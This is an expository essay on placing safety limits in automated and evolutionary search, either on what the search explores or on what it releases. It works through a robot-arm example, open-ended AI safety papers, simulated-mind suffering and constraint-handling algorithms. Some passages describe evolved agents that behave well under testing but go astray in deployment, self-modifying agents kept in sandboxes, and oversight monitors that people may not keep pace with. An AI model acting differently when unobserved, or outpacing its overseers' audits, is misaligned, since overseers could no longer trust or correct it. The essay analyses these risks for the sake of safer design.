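# Where to place safety limits in an automated search: on what it explores or on what it releases

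## Two places to put a safety limit

An automated search is a computer process that generates candidate solutions to a problem, evaluates them, and uses the results to generate more. Researchers use such searches to design neural networks, write algorithms and find programs that control robots. In evolutionary computation, which models the search on biology, candidates reproduce with random changes and the better ones leave more offspring. In many recent systems, a large language model proposes the changes instead. Both kinds of search usually test far more candidates than anyone will use.

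A designer can place safety limits on what an automated search explores, what it releases, or both. An *exploration constraint* limits which candidates the search may generate, evaluate or keep as parents of later ones. An *output gate* checks only the *artifacts*, the candidates that someone puts forward for use outside the search. A constraint can prevent harm while the search is running, but it may also prevent discoveries. A gate interferes much less with discovery, but it can prevent only the harm that would come after release.

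### The loop, with a robot arm as the example

Take a robot arm that hands parts to people at a workbench. Its controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and the company that owns the arm wants a quicker one. It sets up a search with five steps:

1. Generate: the search copies a few existing controllers, the parents, and alters the copies.
2. Evaluate: it runs each copy through a set of handovers and records the speed, the number of dropped parts and the peak force with which the arm touches anything.
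3. Select: it uses these records to choose the parents for the next round. Some searches take the fastest controllers, while others favour controllers that move unlike any earlier one.
4. Store: it writes candidates, logs and results to an *archive*, and later rounds can draw parents from there.
5. Release: someone takes a controller out of the archive and installs it on the arms in daily use.

The first four steps repeat many times before the fifth happens once.

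The company also sets a limit *L* on contact force near people. Robot engineers use limits of this kind. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, describes a mode called power and force limiting, in which the robot usually runs without a safety fence and contact can happen, for instance when someone reaches into the work area and the arm clamps their hand. *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the register of the German standards body DIN, records a project for an international standard on the thresholds that began in June 2025. *F(c)* is the peak force that controller *c* exerts. The controller is *feasible* if *F(c)* ≤ *L* and *infeasible* otherwise. An infeasible controller is not necessarily dangerous, because one that hits a simulated hand at ten times the limit hurts nobody.

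An exploration constraint acts inside the loop, somewhere in the first four steps. An output gate controls what passes from the archive to the factory. How each would affect this search depends largely on where the company runs its tests.

Suppose the company runs the controllers in simulation. Under an exploration constraint, the search discards every controller whose simulated force exceeds *L*. This protects nobody during the search, since nobody is near the arm, and it may discard something useful, because controllers that exceed the limit sometimes have good descendants that meet it. A controller with a fast, violent swing might only need to move more gently over the last few centimetres. With a gate alone, the search keeps the violent controllers in its archive and breeds from them, and the company measures the force of the one it wants to install. It should not take that measurement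 in the same simulator. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from the move from simulation to the real world, which differs from the model in ways the controller never encountered. They suggest studying the problem with two simulators, a cruder one for the search and a more accurate one to stand in for reality.

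Now suppose the company tests on the real floor, with people at the bench. The test itself involves contact with them, so a controller can do harm before it reaches the gate. Only a limit that acts before or during the test can prevent that harm. But nobody knows *F(c)* before the test, because the test measures it. The company has to predict the force from something else, such as a simulator run or the record of similar controllers, or fit hardware that caps the force whatever the controller commands.

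### Generating, evaluating and keeping as a parent

In an automated search, "exploring" a candidate can mean generating it, evaluating it, or keeping it as a parent. A safety limit may apply to only one of these, and much of the confusion about "constraining exploration" comes from failing to distinguish them.

Under a ban on generation, the search never creates a forbidden controller, even as a file. This is possible only if the rule limits something visible in the program text, such as the maximum motor command. A limit on contact force cannot be enforced this way because the force depends on what the arm touches. A ban on generation also adds little safety for the arm, because an unused controller on a disk is harmless. It would matter more in a search whose candidates are dangerous to possess, such as recipes for a pathogen.

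A ban on evaluating lets the file exist but forbids running it. The company could, for example, test every controller in simulation and allow onto the floor only those that stayed under *L* in the test. *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory (2026)* uses a similar split between language-model agents. One agent makes wild proposals that a single cautious agent would have suppressed, and another checks them. So far, its evidence comes only from simulation.

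Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, have dealt with the question of harmful tests for longer. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) distinguish two requirements using the example of a self-driving car, which should not crash while it is learning and should keep to its safety constraints once it is in service. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists several methods that break the constraints during training but still produce a policy that respects them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) aimed to meet both requirements. Their algorithm intervenes during training when the agent is about to do something unsafe, and the trained policy then runs without intervention. In their experiments,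 the algorithm broke constraints far less often during training than standard methods did, but it did not eliminate violations.

A ban on keeping a candidate as a parent comes later still, after the search has run the controller and measured its force. The ban therefore can't prevent harm during the test and affects only the candidate's descendants. If excluding unsafe parents were enough to keep the products safe, the gate would be unnecessary, and this has been tested directly.

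Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly revise programs that check permissions before acting. Each line of revision started from a correct program. Some revisions saved money by reusing a stored permission decision instead of checking again, and they passed every test. After four generations, the researchers changed the rules so that someone upstream could withdraw a permission without the program's local record showing it. The stored decisions were now out of date, and some of the programs went on acting without authority. The researchers then separately varied whether a program had to pass the updated tests to become a parent of further revisions and whether it had to pass them to be put into use. They followed 72 lines of revision for six more generations.

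| Parents judged by | Program in use judged by | Unsafe programs in use at the end (of 72) | Unsafe on independently composed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| old scores | old scores | 22 | 23 |
| updated tests | old scores | 22 | 23 |
| old scores | updated tests | 0 | 2 |
| updated tests | updated tests | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the parents did not change what ran. Checking the program in use removed every failure that the updated tests could detect, even though unsafe programs were still serving as parents. The two failures left on the independent tests disappeared when the researchers also checked parents. This may mean that clean parents help a little where a gate's tests miss failures, but two cases out of 72 are weak evidence. The result also comes only from authorization tasks, with tests that the researchers assume to be correct. The unsafe parents could do no damage because they ran on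 simulated streams of requests, but they could do damage on the factory floor.

In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues also found that a gate can reject every program without determining which one should run in the meantime. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed. A rule to keep the current program left an unsafe one in use every time, while falling back on the original correct program restored safety every time.

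Working systems often limit several of these steps at once. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that edits its own software, runs only in sealed-off containers with the network off by default. The system rejects edits to protected files without grading them, which is a ban on evaluation. If a self-modification brings a suspiciously large gain, the system holds it for review instead of activating it. The agents also cannot publish. Other projects mainly limit what they release. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a search over coding agents that rewrite their own code, kept a full archive of changes and did not use any of the discovered agents in real development environments. *Habitats* (2026), which automates the writing of goals for agents, confines its experiments to simulation and requires independent evaluation and human approval before any real-world use.

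### Why the choice is disputed for open-ended search

An *open-ended search* is meant to keep producing new and varied candidates, with no single final target. This makes both kinds of limit harder to set. Because the purpose is to find things nobody thought of, the designer cannot list the forbidden candidates in advance, and nobody can be sure that the tests run before release will suit the candidates the search produces.

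Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether and how anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. They are doubtful because the designer of such a search sets the incentives of a whole system, much as a regulator does for an economy, instead of specifying the qualities of a product as in an ordinary search. The products may also lie very far from the starting conditions. Their evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so at least some products of evolution respond well to later shaping. But an attempt to raise honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that Australians released against a pest did ecological damage and failed to control the pest.

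That question concerns what the search releases. Separately, they posed a problem they call *selective discovery*, which is finding desirable points in the search space without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. Their example of a catastrophic point is a robot controller that damages the robot. They ask how far a search can avoid such regions, and how much avoiding them hampers the search for a given level of confidence. A search could deliver a safe controller after damaging the robot a hundred times. A gate on releases may be able to stop a harmful controller, but it cannot prevent damage during the search.

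They also sketched two benchmarks for selective discovery. In the simpler one, a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. The other uses an algorithm that keeps the best candidate found in each of many niches. The designer labels some niches desirable and others undesirable, and the search must find high-scoring candidates for the desirable niches without finding any for the undesirable ones. This second benchmark tolerates poor candidates in the undesirable niches, which makes sense when only a competent candidate would be dangerous. A contact-force limit on a real floor needs the stricter rule of the first benchmark. They proposed both benchmarks as projects, reported no results on them, and said they had few confident recommendations.

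Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, thought the problems were reasonable but not special. He expected the work to look much like what deep reinforcement learning needs anyway, differing only in difficulty. If he is right, the methods for safe training carry over but are harder to apply.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper revises a 2025 preprint by the same five people, *Safety Is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, so the two do not corroborate each other. In the formal part of their argument, they call a system open-ended if its output is novel and learnable to an observer. Novel means that if the observer stops learning at time *t*, there will always be later products that are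 harder for that observer to predict. Learnable means that an observer who has seen a longer history predicts better. They then define the estimated risk of a product as the harm the observer expects from it, given what the observer knew at time *t*, and call a product acceptably safe if that risk is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails when one product's risk is below ε and a later product's risk exceeds it.

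This is a reason not to certify a search once and trust it from then on. It is a much weaker objection to a gate that examines every artifact at release, because the gate can use everything learned up to that day, and learnability implies that the extra history helps. The definition also doesn't show that the search will produce harmful artifacts, since an artifact can be hard to predict and still be harmless.

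The constraints they propose would keep the search within a small distance of behaviours already known to be safe. For the arm, that would mean trying only controllers that move much like ones whose force has stayed under *L*. They also suggest budgets on how much complexity or novelty may enter from one product to the next, so that human reviewers can keep up, and a few rules that the search must never break, with language models judging compliance. For oversight, they want people to monitor products, intervene when something looks unsafe and filter what passes into the next round. This filter is a limit on parents, though they list it under oversight. People cannot review every product. FunSearch, a program-writing search, needed about a million iterations to find one useful new heuristic for packing bins. Cheap automatic monitors would therefore screen all products and send the doubtful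 ones to more capable or more expensive reviewers, and the monitors would themselves evolve along with the search. *Hyperagents* (2026), which reports on a self-modifying search with sandboxes and human oversight, raises the similar concern that such systems may come to change faster than people can audit them.

Sheth and colleagues offer all this as research directions and test none of it. They also claim that safety, speed and novelty form a triangle in which gains on any two sides require a loss on the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an agent platform that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. That shows security lagging behind growth in one case but doesn't establish a general rule. In the permission experiments, full checking from the start produced correct programs that still cost over 43% less to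 run than the originals, although that figure excludes the cost of the checking.

They are not entirely clear about how much restriction they want. Their introduction calls for dealing with the risks "before further development", but the title mentions only deployment, and they tell critics that their position is "not that OE development should be broadly constrained". The most workable reading follows their advice to set the balance by application. Art and games can have wide exploration with weaker guarantees, while robotics and other high-stakes fields may need tighter limits on exploration until oversight is good enough. For the arm, this would mean letting simulated controllers press with any force, requiring a safety check before installation, and keeping any search on the real floor close to controllers that the company already knows are gentle.

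## Sorting the safety goal by where the harm would occur

A company that wants its robot search to be "safe" has to say who should be safe, and when. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish an experimenter's *ideal objective*, what the experimenter really wants, from the *explicit incentives* that drive the search. Safety is usually only an implied part of the ideal objective. People who want a faster robot arm also want it not to break anyone's fingers, but the search rewards speed, and the safety requirement may not be written down anywhere. The first step is therefore to write down the safety goal in a way that shows where the harm would occur.

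The safety goal can be about the artifact in use, such as "no installed controller presses on a person with a force above *L*". It can be about events during the search, such as "no test injures anyone or breaks the arm". Or it can be about what the search stores, such as "nobody outside the team can copy a controller that hits hard enough to injure".

The company can sort a goal by imagining that it cancels the project the day before release and installs nothing. If the harm might already have happened by then, the goal is about events during the search. If the harm could still happen while the archive sits on a disk, the goal is about storage. If cancelling removes the danger altogether, the goal is about the artifact in use. Many everyday goals are really two goals. For example, "The arm should not hurt people" covers both the tests and the installed controllers, and the company needs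 an answer for each.

A statement like "the search must not explore violent controllers" is already an exploration constraint, not a safety goal in this sense. Anyone who starts from it has chosen where to place the limit before examining that choice. The company should instead write down the harm the rule would prevent.

### When a gate is enough

Suppose the company relies on an output gate alone and someone gets hurt anyway. Either the harm happened before any controller was in use, or a controller in use caused it. If a controller in use caused it, that controller either went around the gate or passed it. And if it passed, either the test could not have shown the fault, or it could have and missed it. That leaves four ways to fail, and one condition rules out each of them:

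1. *Containment*: nothing before the gate can cause the harm.
2. *Coverage*: every route to use passes the gate.
3. *Detection*: the gate's test can reveal the harmful property.
4. *Tolerable error*: the mistakes that remain are acceptable.

Together, the four conditions are sufficient. If containment holds, any harm must come from a controller in use. If coverage holds, that controller passed the gate, and if detection holds, the test could have revealed its flaw. Harm can then come only from mistakes in testing, which the company has decided it can accept.

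Each condition is also necessary, in the sense that a company without it is relying on luck or some other safeguard. We can see this by removing one condition at a time while keeping the other three.

Without containment, a controller being tested on the real floor could break a worker's finger, and even a flawless release gate would reject it only after the injury.

Without coverage, people can be harmed even if the search runs safely in simulation and the gate is flawless. If a technician copies a promising controller from the archive to a spare arm, a colleague who reaches in could be hurt. A manager who installs a controller that failed the test also bypasses the gate. If an installed controller keeps adjusting itself, the version in use may no longer be the one that passed. Even when a program doesn't change, its test result can become outdated, as happened in the permission experiments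 of Zhang and colleagues when the rules for withdrawing a permission changed. Coverage therefore has to apply to controllers that stay in use as well as those coming into use.

Without detection, every controller goes to the gate, where an instrument measures the arm's force in fifty positions. One controller pushes hard only when a second person reaches in from the left. None of the fifty positions includes a second person, so this controller passes even though every reading is correct.

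When the tolerable error condition fails, the gate tests for the right thing, but its force gauge is a little unreliable and occasionally reads below *L* for a controller whose force is above *L*. How much this matters depends on how severe the harm is and how many controllers the company releases. The company might accept a rare miss that leaves a bruise, but it should not accept the same rate of misses if each one crushes a hand.

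Detection should be kept separate from tolerable error because the two need different remedies, even though a test that cannot detect a fault is equivalent to one that misses it every time. Repeating the measurement helps with an unreliable gauge, but the test without a second person would pass the same controller however often it was repeated.

Detection becomes harder when the search produces agents that can themselves learn. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that such agents have their own incentives, which may differ from those of the search that made them. They give the example of hunger, which helped human ancestors survive. In rich countries, more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation, because the drive stayed the same when the surroundings changed. Similarly, a drive that makes an agent behave well throughout its tests could lead it badly astray in a different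 environment.

A gate could examine an agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour. But existing methods for analysing those workings often need a person to do the analysis and suit only particular kinds of neural network, and an open-ended search may invent a kind that they can't analyse. Real-world tests of behaviour are also difficult when agents interact with one another, as they do in many open-ended searches, because a realistic test would need many physical robots at once.

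### Eight goals and the condition each puts in doubt

| Goal | Where the harm would occur | Condition most in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bracket designed by the search holds its rated load | In use | Tolerable error | A load test measures the property directly, but readings scatter and manufactured copies differ |
| A released program has a proved property, such as never commanding a motor above a cap | In use | Detection | The proof settles the stated property, which may not be the one that hurts people |
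| A released agent does not behave harmfully in conditions that arise only in use | In use | Detection | The tests before release do not reproduce those conditions |
| A controller that keeps learning after installation stays under *L* | In use | Coverage | The version that runs is not the version that passed |
| No test injures a person or damages a robot | During the search | Containment | The test itself does the harm |
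| The search does not break into outside computer systems | During the search | Containment | A candidate that runs code may reach a network before anyone reviews it |
| Nobody steals a dangerous design | In storage | Coverage | A thief takes the design from the archive and never meets the gate |
| The search does not harm its own candidates | During the search | Containment | The possible victim is inside the search |

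The third column gives the condition most in doubt, but others are usually in doubt too. A bracket that survives one heavy load may still crack after a million light ones, so detection is also in doubt for the load goal. By contrast, the proof leaves very little room for error about the statement it proves, and the difficulty is choosing that statement. A company could have a perfect proof of a cap on motor commands and still know little about the force on a person's hand, which the program text alone does not determine.

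Theft is the least obvious row to sort. It belongs under storage, even though the harm comes when the thief uses the design, because cancelling the release would not reduce the danger. The severity also depends on the domain, since a stolen arm controller is mostly a commercial loss, while a stolen pathogen recipe could kill people.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe two imaginary societies. One shares all its scientific findings without restriction, which risks spreading better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. In the other, a central agency controls both what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, which seems likely to hold back progress. The comparison combines limits on research with limits on sharing, but an automated search can apply them separately. A company can keep its archive private without restricting what the search explores, although it must then keep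 the archive secure.

### Harm to the candidates themselves

Violent controllers are harmless in simulation only if the simulated worker feels nothing. Few people would worry about a crude model of a hand. But suppose the company wants more realistic tests and evolves simulated workers alongside the controllers, so that the workers learn to flinch, dodge and anticipate the arm. The workers are then candidates in the search too. If they can suffer, the search does harm at every step, because it puts them through millions of collisions, deletes most of them and breeds from the rest.

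The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computer *mind crime*. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, summarises his main example, in which an AI simulates humans to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI might also create simulated people to blackmail someone, or to make outsiders unsure whether they are in a simulation themselves.

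Bostrom considers a superintelligent AI that could run trillions of such minds, so its victims could outnumber those of any genocide in history. He doesn't claim that creating sentient simulations is always wrong, since much depends on how their inhabitants live. But he thinks mind crime is especially hard to avoid when people use evolutionary methods to produce human-like intelligence, at least if the process resembles biological evolution, which involves a great deal of suffering.

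No output gate can prevent candidates from suffering during testing. An output gate can contain a harm only if nothing before the gate can cause it, and here the tests themselves harm the candidates. Sealing the search more tightly would not help, because a sandbox protects the people outside from what is inside. Even a gate that could identify every candidate that had suffered would do so only after the suffering had occurred.

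The gate might even add to the harm, because a company may well delete what the gate rejects. A commentary on Bostrom's argument, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, mentions deleting simulated beings, alongside torturing them, as a possible moral catastrophe. The company could screen candidates before running them, but that would be an exploration constraint.

All this depends on whether a candidate can suffer. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, an essay on Bostrom's website, acknowledges that there are no agreed criteria for when a system has experiences such as pleasure and pain, and that some people doubt any machine could be conscious. Even if a system were sentient, it might be unclear how people ought to treat it. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) adds that some simulated minds may be simple preprogrammed characters, or "p-zombies", which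 behave just as conscious beings do but experience nothing. If the simulated workers are like this, they could appear to be in pain without feeling any.

These doubts are strongest for simple systems. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) says that characters in the computer game The Sims lack genuine autonomy and consciousness. It finds the case more compelling for *simulants*, its name for digital minds that live mainly inside simulated worlds, because they would need consistent goals and desires over long periods to be convincing. Simulants would also run around the clock and could become the largest share of all digital minds.

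An evolutionary search may be more likely than most processes to produce such a mind. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (2017) says that nobody yet knows how virtual agents could acquire consciousness, but presumes they would do so over many generations of adapting and learning. It is also unclear which traits a designer would have to build in first, so the company couldn't be sure that leaving one out would prevent consciousness. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) reports Brian Tomasik's bolder argument that even the reinforcement learning agents of that time could have moral weight.

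Others accept that simulated minds could matter but dispute how much. The IEET commentary ranks mind crime below the two other disasters Bostrom describes alongside it, because those harm humans directly. In those disasters, an AI carries out its goal destructively or turns the world's resources into infrastructure. One commenter in the reading group doubted that mind crime belonged on the same list, because it wouldn't stop humans from going about their lives and could easily happen more than once.

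Another commenter thought its importance depended on how much of it occurred. If an AI mistreated simulated people only until it was mature enough to see that this was wrong, the harm would be large, but the benefits could far outweigh it. If the AI never stopped, the harm might outweigh any good it did. This is less reassuring for a search than for a single early lapse, because if one simulated worker can suffer, others built the same way probably can too, and the search runs a great many of them.

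These replies affect whether the company should adopt the goal and how much it should give up for it, but they don't make the gate more useful. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* suggests a protection that would work while the simulation runs, which is to turn the simulated beings into p-zombies whenever their pain passes a certain threshold and leave them only with false memories of it. This would require measuring the pain and removing the experience without changing the behaviour, and nobody knows how to do either. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* offers its theory as a small, very preliminary step towards ethical standards for the treatment of algorithms. For now, a company that takes the possibility of simulated suffering seriously has only crude measures, such as keeping its simulated workers simple, running fewer of them, or making the collisions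 milder.

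## Choosing how the search treats forbidden candidates

Suppose the company runs its search in simulation, where violent controllers hurt nobody, and has a gate for the controller it will install. The search will still produce controllers that exceed *L*, and the company has to decide how the search should treat them. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this *constraint handling*. They mostly study it for constraints unrelated to safety, such as budgets, load limits and machine capacity, but a designer with a safety limit faces the same choice of rules.

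The problem arises because most searches create new candidates without regard to the constraints. *Mutation* alters one candidate at random, and *crossover* combines parts of two. Either can produce a forbidden candidate from permitted ones.

Each candidate *x* has two scores. The *objective* *Z(x)* measures how good the candidate is, for instance how many handovers a controller completes per minute. The *violation measure* *v(x)* is the amount by which the candidate breaks the constraint, and it is zero for a feasible candidate. A controller that presses 20 newtons harder than *L* has a violation of 20. When there are several constraints, researchers often add up the separate violations.

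### The death penalty

The simplest rule, known as the *death penalty*, is to discard every infeasible candidate. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, notes that it takes little computation, because the search never has to measure how badly a candidate violates the constraints. It suits problems where the feasible region is convex and makes up a reasonably large part of the search space. In a convex region, the straight line between any two feasible candidates stays feasible, so a search can move between them in small permitted steps.

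In many problems, forbidden designs separate groups of allowed ones. Suppose there are two families of gentle controller, one that reaches slowly and one that swings fast and brakes early, and every design between them hits harder than the limit *L*. A search that starts among the slow controllers and discards every design that exceeds *L* can reach the fast ones only if a single change crosses the whole gap. Michalewicz observes in *Heuristic Methods for Evolutionary Computation Techniques* that a search can often reach the optimum more easily if it can cross an infeasible region.

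The main weakness of the death penalty is that it discards whatever the search could have learned from infeasible candidates. This is worst at the start, because if all the initial candidates are infeasible, they all have a fitness of zero and the search cannot rank them by how close they are to being feasible. The company avoids this initial problem by starting from controllers that already work.

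### Penalty functions

Most genetic algorithms, the best-known kind of evolutionary search, keep infeasible candidates but mark them down. The search ranks candidates by their fitness

*W(x)* = *Z(x)* − *P(x)*,

where the penalty *P(x)* is zero for feasible candidates and usually grows with the violation. The simplest version is *P(x)* = *r* · *v(x)*, with a fixed number *r* that sets how much each unit of violation costs.

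The ranking then depends on *r*. Suppose *L* is 100 newtons. Controller A makes 10 handovers a minute with a peak force of 95 newtons, and controller B makes 14 with a peak of 120. A's fitness is 10 for any *r*, and B's is 14 − 20*r*, so the forbidden controller wins only if *r* is below 0.2. *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) calls this value the *critical penalty coefficient* of the pair. Each pair has its own, and the pairs change with each generation. If *r* is below all of them, the search behaves as if there were no limit, and if *r* is above all of them, an infeasible controller's speed has no effect on its ranking.

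The usual advice is to keep the penalty as low as possible, just above the level at which an infeasible candidate would come out best. In Coello Coello's account, a heavy penalty drives the search quickly into the interior of the feasible region, and the search cannot then return to the boundary, where the best designs often lie. A light penalty lets the search spend much of its time among infeasible candidates, and it may even settle on one. But following the advice requires knowing where the boundary is, and often nobody does, for instance when the constraint is the output of a simulator, as it is for the arm.

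Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, conclude that there is no known way to compute the size of a penalty from basic principles. People have tried many substitutes for a principle:

- Homaifar and colleagues defined several levels of violation for each constraint, with a separate penalty for each level. With six constraints and two levels, the designer has to choose 30 numbers.
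- Joines and Houck raised the penalty as the search went on, so that it could roam early and had to comply later. Runarsson and Yao doubt that such schedules work when the best permitted design is far from the best design overall, because the lenient early phase leads the search away from where it needs to end up.
- Bean and Hadj-Alouane let the search adjust its own penalty. It falls if the best candidate has been feasible for several generations in a row, and rises if the best has been infeasible for as long.

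Even with a good *r*, the violation measure can be misleading. Michalewicz gives the example of a knapsack that holds 99 units of weight and two overfull packings of equal value, one weighing 100 and the other 105. The first looks closer to feasible, but if it consists of five items of 20 units each, repairing it means removing a fifth of the load. The second might need to lose only one nearly worthless item of 6 units. Similarly, a controller that presses slightly too hard because its whole motion is too fast may be further from a good permitted design than one that hits very hard because of a single late command.

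### Repair

A search can instead turn each infeasible candidate into a feasible one. In the knapsack problem, it removes items until the rest fit. Genocop III, a program by Michalewicz and Nazhiyath, uses a more general method for numerical problems. It takes an infeasible candidate *s* and a feasible one *r* and tries points on the line between them until one satisfies every constraint. One version tries the point halfway to *r*, then three quarters of the way, then seven eighths, and so on. The company could do the same by blending the settings of a violent controller with those of a gentle one, if the two have the same structure.

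Once a candidate has been repaired, the search can either use the repaired version only to score the original, which stays in the population unchanged, or replace the original with it. Orvosh and Davis reported that replacing 5% of originals worked best on problems of combining and ordering items. Michalewicz found no such rule on many problems of that type, while 15% worked best in his first ten numerical test cases. These results suggest that the best rate depends on the problem.

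Repair works well when forbidden candidates are easy to fix, but each problem needs its own procedure. For most scheduling and timetabling problems, finding a repair can be as hard as solving the problem. Coello Coello adds that some repair procedures strongly bias the search. For example, if the company always repaired violent controllers by slowing them down, the search would keep finding slow controllers and might never find the fast swing that brakes early.

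### Decoders and operators that produce only feasible candidates

A search can sometimes be set up so that infeasible candidates never arise. A *decoder* treats each candidate as a set of instructions for building a feasible design. For the knapsack, a candidate can be a list of items, and the decoder goes down the list and packs each item that fits. A list in any order then yields a legal packing.

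Special *operators* also keep candidates feasible by how they create offspring. The original Genocop handled only linear constraints, which make the feasible region convex. If *X* and *Y* are feasible, so is every mixture *aX* + (1 − *a*)*Y* with *a* between 0 and 1. Crossover can therefore mix two feasible parents and always produce feasible offspring. This guarantee fails when the region has gaps or dents, and the program also needs a feasible candidate to start from.

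A good encoding should also have *locality*, meaning that a small change to the instructions makes a small change to the design. Michalewicz's example of a travelling salesman who must visit nine cities once each shows how this can fail. One encoding describes a tour by positions in the list of cities not yet visited, so "1, 1, 2" means "take the first city on the list, then the first of those remaining, then the second of those remaining". Swapping the tails of any two such lists, called crossover, still produces legal tours. One parent's tour ends 9, 4, 6, 3, 2. After crossover, the offspring has the same instructions for its last five stops, but its tour ends 9, 7, 8, 6, 5 because different cities were left by then. The offspring's tour is legal but keeps little of that parent's ending.

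Decoders and special operators amount to a ban on generation, so for the arm they can cap motor commands but not contact force.

### Stochastic ranking

Stochastic ranking goes back to letting infeasible candidates compete, but without a penalty. Kalyanmoy Deb had already proposed a way to compare candidates without *r*, which Coello Coello sets out as three rules. A feasible candidate always beats an infeasible one, two feasible candidates compete on the objective, and two infeasible ones compete on the violation. However, the search tends to lose variety under these rules. Michalewicz also questions whether a mediocre feasible candidate should always beat an infeasible one right next to the optimum.

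Runarsson and Yao's method randomly ignores Deb's first and third rules in some comparisons. It puts the population in random order, then goes through the list repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. When both neighbours are feasible, the one with the better objective wins. When at least one is infeasible, the method compares them on the objective with probability *p* and on the violation otherwise. In the tests, *p* was 0.45, and the best 30 of 200 candidates produced the next generation. With *p* at 0.45, controller B would beat controller A in 45% of their direct comparisons. A forbidden controller slower than A would lose every time.

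The designer still has to choose *p*, but this is easier than choosing *r*, because *p* is a probability, whereas *r* is an exchange rate between newtons and handovers. *p* should be below one half so that feasible candidates have the advantage. As *p* approached one half in Runarsson and Yao's tests, feasible candidates became very hard to find, except on a problem whose best design was feasible anyway. The book chapter *Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* justifies the method by arguing that different penalty functions amount to different ways of selecting parents, so a designer may as well control the selection directly.

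### Two populations that never compete

All the methods that let infeasible candidates compete need some exchange rate, or some lottery, between speed and force. The feasible-infeasible two-population algorithm, or *FI-2Pop*, avoids this by never comparing a feasible candidate with an infeasible one. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2003), in *Exploring a Two-Population Genetic Algorithm*, introduced it, and the 2008 paper examines how it works. The later version has these steps:

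1. Fill two populations. The algorithm generates random candidates and keeps the feasible ones until it has 50 or has made 5,000 attempts. It then collects infeasible ones in the same way.
2. Breed from the feasible population. It scores these candidates on the objective alone, gives better ones a greater chance of becoming parents, and creates 50 offspring by crossover and mutation.
3. Sort the offspring. Those that satisfy every constraint join the pool for the next feasible population, and the others join the infeasible pool.
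4. Trim the infeasible pool to 50, judging its members on the violation measure alone.
5. Breed from the infeasible population. The algorithm creates 50 more offspring and sorts them in the same way.
6. Trim the feasible pool to 50, judging its members on the objective alone and always keeping the best one.
7. Repeat from step 2. After 5,000 generations, return the best feasible candidate.

Parents from different populations never mate. The populations influence each other only when parents that satisfy the constraint produce an offspring that violates it, or the reverse.

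Since the algorithm returns only feasible candidates, it combines free exploration with a gate. It may create, measure and breed from as many forbidden candidates as it likes, and the check in steps 3 and 5 decides which candidates are eligible to be the result. The other methods differ in how far they let an infeasible candidate get:

| Method | Does the search create infeasible candidates? | What does it have to measure on them? | Can they become parents? |
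|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | Yes | Whether they break the constraint | No |
| Penalty function | Yes | Violation and objective | Yes, at a disadvantage |
| Repair | Yes | Whether they break the constraint | Only where the search keeps the unrepaired original |
| Decoders and feasible-only operators | No | Nothing | No |
| Stochastic ranking | Yes | Violation and objective | Yes, if they rank high enough |
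| FI-2Pop | Yes | Violation | Yes, in their own population |

If the company has to run a controller to measure its force, even the death penalty comes too late to prevent harm in the test. It only stops a forbidden controller from becoming a parent. Every other method in the table also comes too late, except decoders and feasible-only operators, which cannot enforce a force limit. None of these methods therefore makes real-world tests safe on its own. In simulation, where the tests are harmless, the company can choose among them by how well they search.

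### The Yuan run

To see how FI-2Pop works, Kimbrough and colleagues followed one run on a test problem they call Yuan, after the first author of the 1988 paper it comes from. A candidate consists of three continuous variables, *x*₁ to *x*₃, and four switches, *y*₁ to *y*₄, each 0 or 1. The aim is to minimise the objective. Without constraints, the best values for the continuous variables would be 1, 2 and 3, but nine constraints keep them lower. The best published solution has a value of 4.5796, with the continuous variables at 0.2, 0.8 and 1.908 and the switches at (1,1,0,1). This solution is at the limit of five of the nine constraints.

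With populations of 50, the search came within about 0.5% of the optimum by generation 136, when its best feasible candidate had a value of 4.6036. The remaining generations went into small refinements, and at the end of the run the best value matched the published optimum to four decimal places. The following figures are averages over stretches of 100 generations:

| Generations | Best feasible value | Average violation in the infeasible population | Feasible offspring of infeasible parents, per generation | Infeasible offspring of feasible parents, per generation |
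|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 5.2225 | 0.2824 | 3.54 | 7.30 |
| 900–999 | 4.5941 | 0.2005 | 3.41 | 6.62 |
| 1900–1999 | 4.5812 | 0.0453 | 3.31 | 6.40 |
| 2900–2999 | 4.5799 | 0.0858 | 3.04 | 6.48 |
| 3900–3999 | 4.5798 | 0.0501 | 2.70 | 6.33 |
| 4900–4999 | 4.5797 | 0.0126 | 3.29 | 4.82 |

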